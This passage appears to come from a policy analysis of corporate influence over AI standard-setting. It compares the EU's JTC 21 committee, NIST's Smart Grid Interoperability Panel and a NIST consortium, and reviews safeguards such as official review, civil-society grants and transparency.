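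The experts eventually agreed to go through the subject line by line and keep the international wording where it fitted. The Commission separately ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for this part of the Act. In October 2026 a European standard on quality management became the first of the requested standards to appear, according to the European Parliament Research briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

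The companies lost the main argument even though they far outnumbered civil society on the committee, but they still had considerable influence over where the discussion began. More than a third of the standards under development closely resembled international ones, and company employees had edited six of the seven international standards with a listed editor. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the work, explained that a firm can offer its internal policy as a first draft, which every later participant then has to argue for changing. The software trade body BSA tried something similar in the United States when it asked NIST to use its new documentation template.

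The dispute also delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that large companies wanted such delays. The novelty of the work could also explain them. According to slides presented to the Council of the EU, the standards were the first of their kind and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the EU later cited the missing standards as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk AI. Some rules that were due to apply in August 2026 will now apply in December 2027, and the rest in August 2028. Delays in the consortium's work would not postpone any legal duty, so firms have less to gain from them.

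### The shortcut of October 2025

To catch up, the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures in October 2025. A small group of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in the Public Enquiry, it would skip the Formal Vote, and comments from the Enquiry would wait for the next version of the standard.

In *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN-CENELEC defended the measures as temporary and said that working groups would still see each draft and could make final comments, and that the Enquiry would remain open to everyone. But several of the people most involved opposed the change, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025). The law firm CMS reported in *Speed vs Safety* (2025) that committee members had warned of damage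 to consensus.

The warning is plausible, because the people who are "already active" in a committee tend to be those whose employers can spare them. But it is unclear who joined the drafting group, which could have included a trade unionist as easily as someone from Microsoft. The committee gave up some of its consultation and gained little speed, since only the quality management standard had been published by late October 2026, a year after the shortcut.

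JTC 21 is a poor test of whether firms avoid measuring dangerous capabilities, because nobody has asked it to measure them. By October 2026 the Commission had requested no standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. It directs their developers to a voluntary code of practice instead. Public officials made the largest decision about what to leave out, as they did in the consortium.

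### The Smart Grid Interoperability Panel

The Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007 made NIST responsible for coordinating standards that would let devices on the electricity grid work together, so that a utility's software could, for example, read a meter from any manufacturer. NIST created the Smart Grid Interoperability Panel for this purpose in 2009, and more than 700 organisations joined.

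According to the 2012 edition of NIST's *Framework and Roadmap for Smart Grid Interoperability Standards*, each panel member belonged to one of 22 stakeholder categories, and each category had a seat on the governing board, alongside a few members at large. Organisations that took part regularly had one vote each in the full panel, however many people they sent. Panel members therefore had more formal power than consortium members do.

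The categories prevented any one industry from filling the board, but they did not balance business against the public. Electric utilities had three categories, and others covered equipment makers, software developers, power producers, testing companies and venture capital. All consumers, from households to factories, shared one. Giving each category an equal vote can still produce a large business majority if most of the categories are types of business.

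The panel mostly left existing organisations to write the standards. It looked for gaps, decided which were urgent and asked a suitable body to fill them. One such project produced a common format for energy-use data, which helped make possible Green Button, a service that lets American households download their own records. The panel also kept a catalogue of standards that its members had reviewed.

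Nearly all of this was interoperability work, which Congress had assigned, so it is not evidence of capture. The panel's members also worked on possible harms. Its cybersecurity group helped NIST produce guidelines in 2010 that included a volume on privacy, a concern because a meter's readings can reveal when a family is at home. A panel with many company members could evidently do some work on risk, at least when those companies were also worried about hackers and angry customers.

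The standards were not automatically binding. The 2007 law required the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to adopt standards once it found enough consensus behind them. In July 2011 it considered five groups of standards and adopted none because it found too little consensus. So a regulator could refuse what the panel's process had produced, much as the European Commission can.

NIST paid for the panel's administration at first. In 2013 a non-profit company, SGIP 2.0, took over with funding mainly from its members, and it merged with the Smart Electric Power Alliance in 2017. One would expect the switch to members' money to favour those who could afford the dues and the projects they wanted. This is a guess, because no study seems to have compared the panel's priorities before and after the switch. That gap is the most relevant one in the record because NIST could hand over the consortium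 in the same way.

### What interviews show about AI companies

The most direct research on AI companies' influence is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024). Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 US AI policy experts about which outcomes would amount to regulatory capture, which companies were trying to influence policy, and how.

| Channel of influence | Interviews in which it came up, out of 17 |
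| --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, for instance through research funding | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

The experts mainly feared no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. The last fear is close to the worry about the consortium. Agenda-setting came up more often than lobbying, which suggests that the experts thought influence often begins before anyone has proposed a rule.

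But the numbers are counts of interviews rather than acts of influence, so a channel that came up seven times could matter more than one that came up 15 times, particularly if it is hard to see from outside. The 17 experts were not a random sample, so their answers are no basis for estimating what most people in AI policy believe. They were also discussing policy in general, including legislation, and a company that can persuade senators to talk about competition with China may not know how to influence a working group on documentation templates.

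Later studies look more closely at standards, though mostly in Europe. In *Making digital regulation work*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) found that participation and influence in the committees were unbalanced, and warned that the standards could become a barrier for start-ups. This criticism comes partly from within industry, since Kilian runs a company that tests AI and sits on the board of the German AI association, and Jäck works for an institute linked to a venture capital firm. Their finding suggests that small companies can lose to large ones in the same committee, though it also suits the businesses they represent.

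Karen Yeung and her colleague Shaw argue that rich companies can influence the content of standards in ways that weaken protection for the people affected, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. They want the Commission itself to preside over standards for politically disputed digital products. Their argument is about what the process allows, and showing how often companies succeed would require more cases like the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001.

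### How far the comparison goes

| | The consortium | JTC 21 | Smart Grid panel | US AI policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who votes | nobody; NIST decides | national standards organisations | member organisations and an elected board | legislators |
| Who pays | NIST and members each pay their own staff | participants or their employers, with some EU grants | NIST at first, later mainly members | taxpayers pay officials; companies pay lobbyists |
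| Who drafts | NIST, with members' advice | experts in working groups | mostly outside standards organisations | officials and legislators' staff |
| Are the results binding? | only if someone else adopts them | voluntary, but with a legal benefit | only if a regulator adopts them | laws and regulations are |

The lesson about drafting applies best to the consortium. Participating in any of these bodies takes time and technical knowledge, and large companies have more of both. A company's first draft could frame a consortium document, as it could a European one. But NIST staff are usually in charge of the drafting, which makes a company's framing easier to resist than in a working group where its employee is the editor.

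The evidence on voting is less useful because national delegations, an important route to influence for companies in Europe, have no equivalent in the consortium. Lessons about money apply only partly, since consortium members pay a small fee and the main cost in both places is staff time.

Who chooses the subjects may matter more than any of the four differences in the table. The Commission chose them for JTC 21, Congress chose the subject for the Smart Grid panel, and NIST chooses for the consortium. ISO and IEC respond to proposals from their members, which are national bodies, rather than setting their own agenda, as Fort explains in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). Fort found that standards organisations had concentrated first on terminology and then on management processes, and that measurement and testing needed more work.

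That is roughly the pattern one would expect if members were choosing what suited firms, but it could also be a sensible order, because people have to agree on what words mean before they can agree on a test. Still, the finding matters for the consortium's zero drafts, which NIST hopes to send to the same international committee. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies dominated that committee even more than the European one. Industry may therefore have the most influence on a zero draft after it leaves NIST.

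Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, said that standards organisations tend to describe a process for companies to follow, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome. A provider might follow every prescribed step for finding bias in its data and still sell a biased system. The consortium could have the same problem even if it kept every subject on its agenda. For example, a task group on biological risks could produce a procedure for choosing tests without ever deciding which results would be worrying.

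### Safeguards and their record

Official review has the best evidence behind it. In February 2025 about a dozen EU officials checked all of JTC 21's drafts against a list of criteria, including whether tests were reproducible. They found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. Together with the ruling on ISO/IEC 42001, this shows that a public body with its own experts can catch unsuitable work before it takes effect. NIST has experts and makes the final decision, but it has no equivalent of the AI Act to check drafts against. If its priorities change with the government's, its criteria for judging drafts will change too.

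The EU also funds four organisations from outside big business, which represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment in European standards work. Their grants cover all of that work, not just AI, and total about €4.2 million in an average year. The largest, €1.65 million, goes to the small firms' organisation, while the trade unions' organisation gets €366,000. If an expert costs €100,000 a year, the trade unions' grant would pay for three or four people to follow every European standard that affects workers.

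These grants have funded active participation. The small firms' organisation leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, the consumers' organisation has experts in every working group, and the trade unions' organisation leads a task group on inclusiveness. According to the Commission, the four funded organisations have become more active as funding has grown. But they have no votes, and the Commission concedes that long procedures and a lack of skills still hold them back. Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing their requests with the final text.

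NIST cannot copy the grants under the consortium's agreement, which does not let it pay members, but it could reserve places for different interests, as the Smart Grid panel did. The EU has tried a simpler version in a forum that advises on the AI Act. In November 2026, the forum's members elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and another to represent non-commercial views (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It is too early to judge the effect. The Smart Grid panel's example suggests that much depends on how the categories are defined and who defines them.

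A public authority can also keep the option of writing the rules itself. Under the AI Act, the Commission may issue "common specifications" if the standards are inadequate. It has not used this power for AI so far. In October 2026 it proposed clarifying when it could issue common specifications in general, setting firmer deadlines, and widening participation for smaller firms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The threat of common specifications might discourage participants from stalling, but it did not prevent the delays of 2025.

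Openness has the weakest record, mainly because JTC 21 has hardly tried it. The committee published an overview of its projects in 2024, and its inclusiveness group issues a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, but it keeps agendas, minutes and participants' names private. The consortium is slightly more open, since NIST publishes the names of member organisations. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked whether the secrecy allowed for democratic control, the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) cited the standards organisations' code of conduct. But that code restricts what participants may reveal about one another when they share information that is not in the official minutes.

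Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 because it wanted the Commission to apply the Commission's own expert-group rules, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI, along with its expertise. That is a good reason not to ban conflicts of interest, but a much weaker reason not to publish them. The Commission also argued that releasing working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards. NIST could not make that argument, because it gives its publications away.

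In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, a decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission had taken real steps to hold the standards organisations to account and to involve civil society. The Ombudsman nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the organisations' procedures more transparent. If minutes and affiliations become public, researchers will be able to check for the first time whether the participants with the most colleagues present usually get the text they want.
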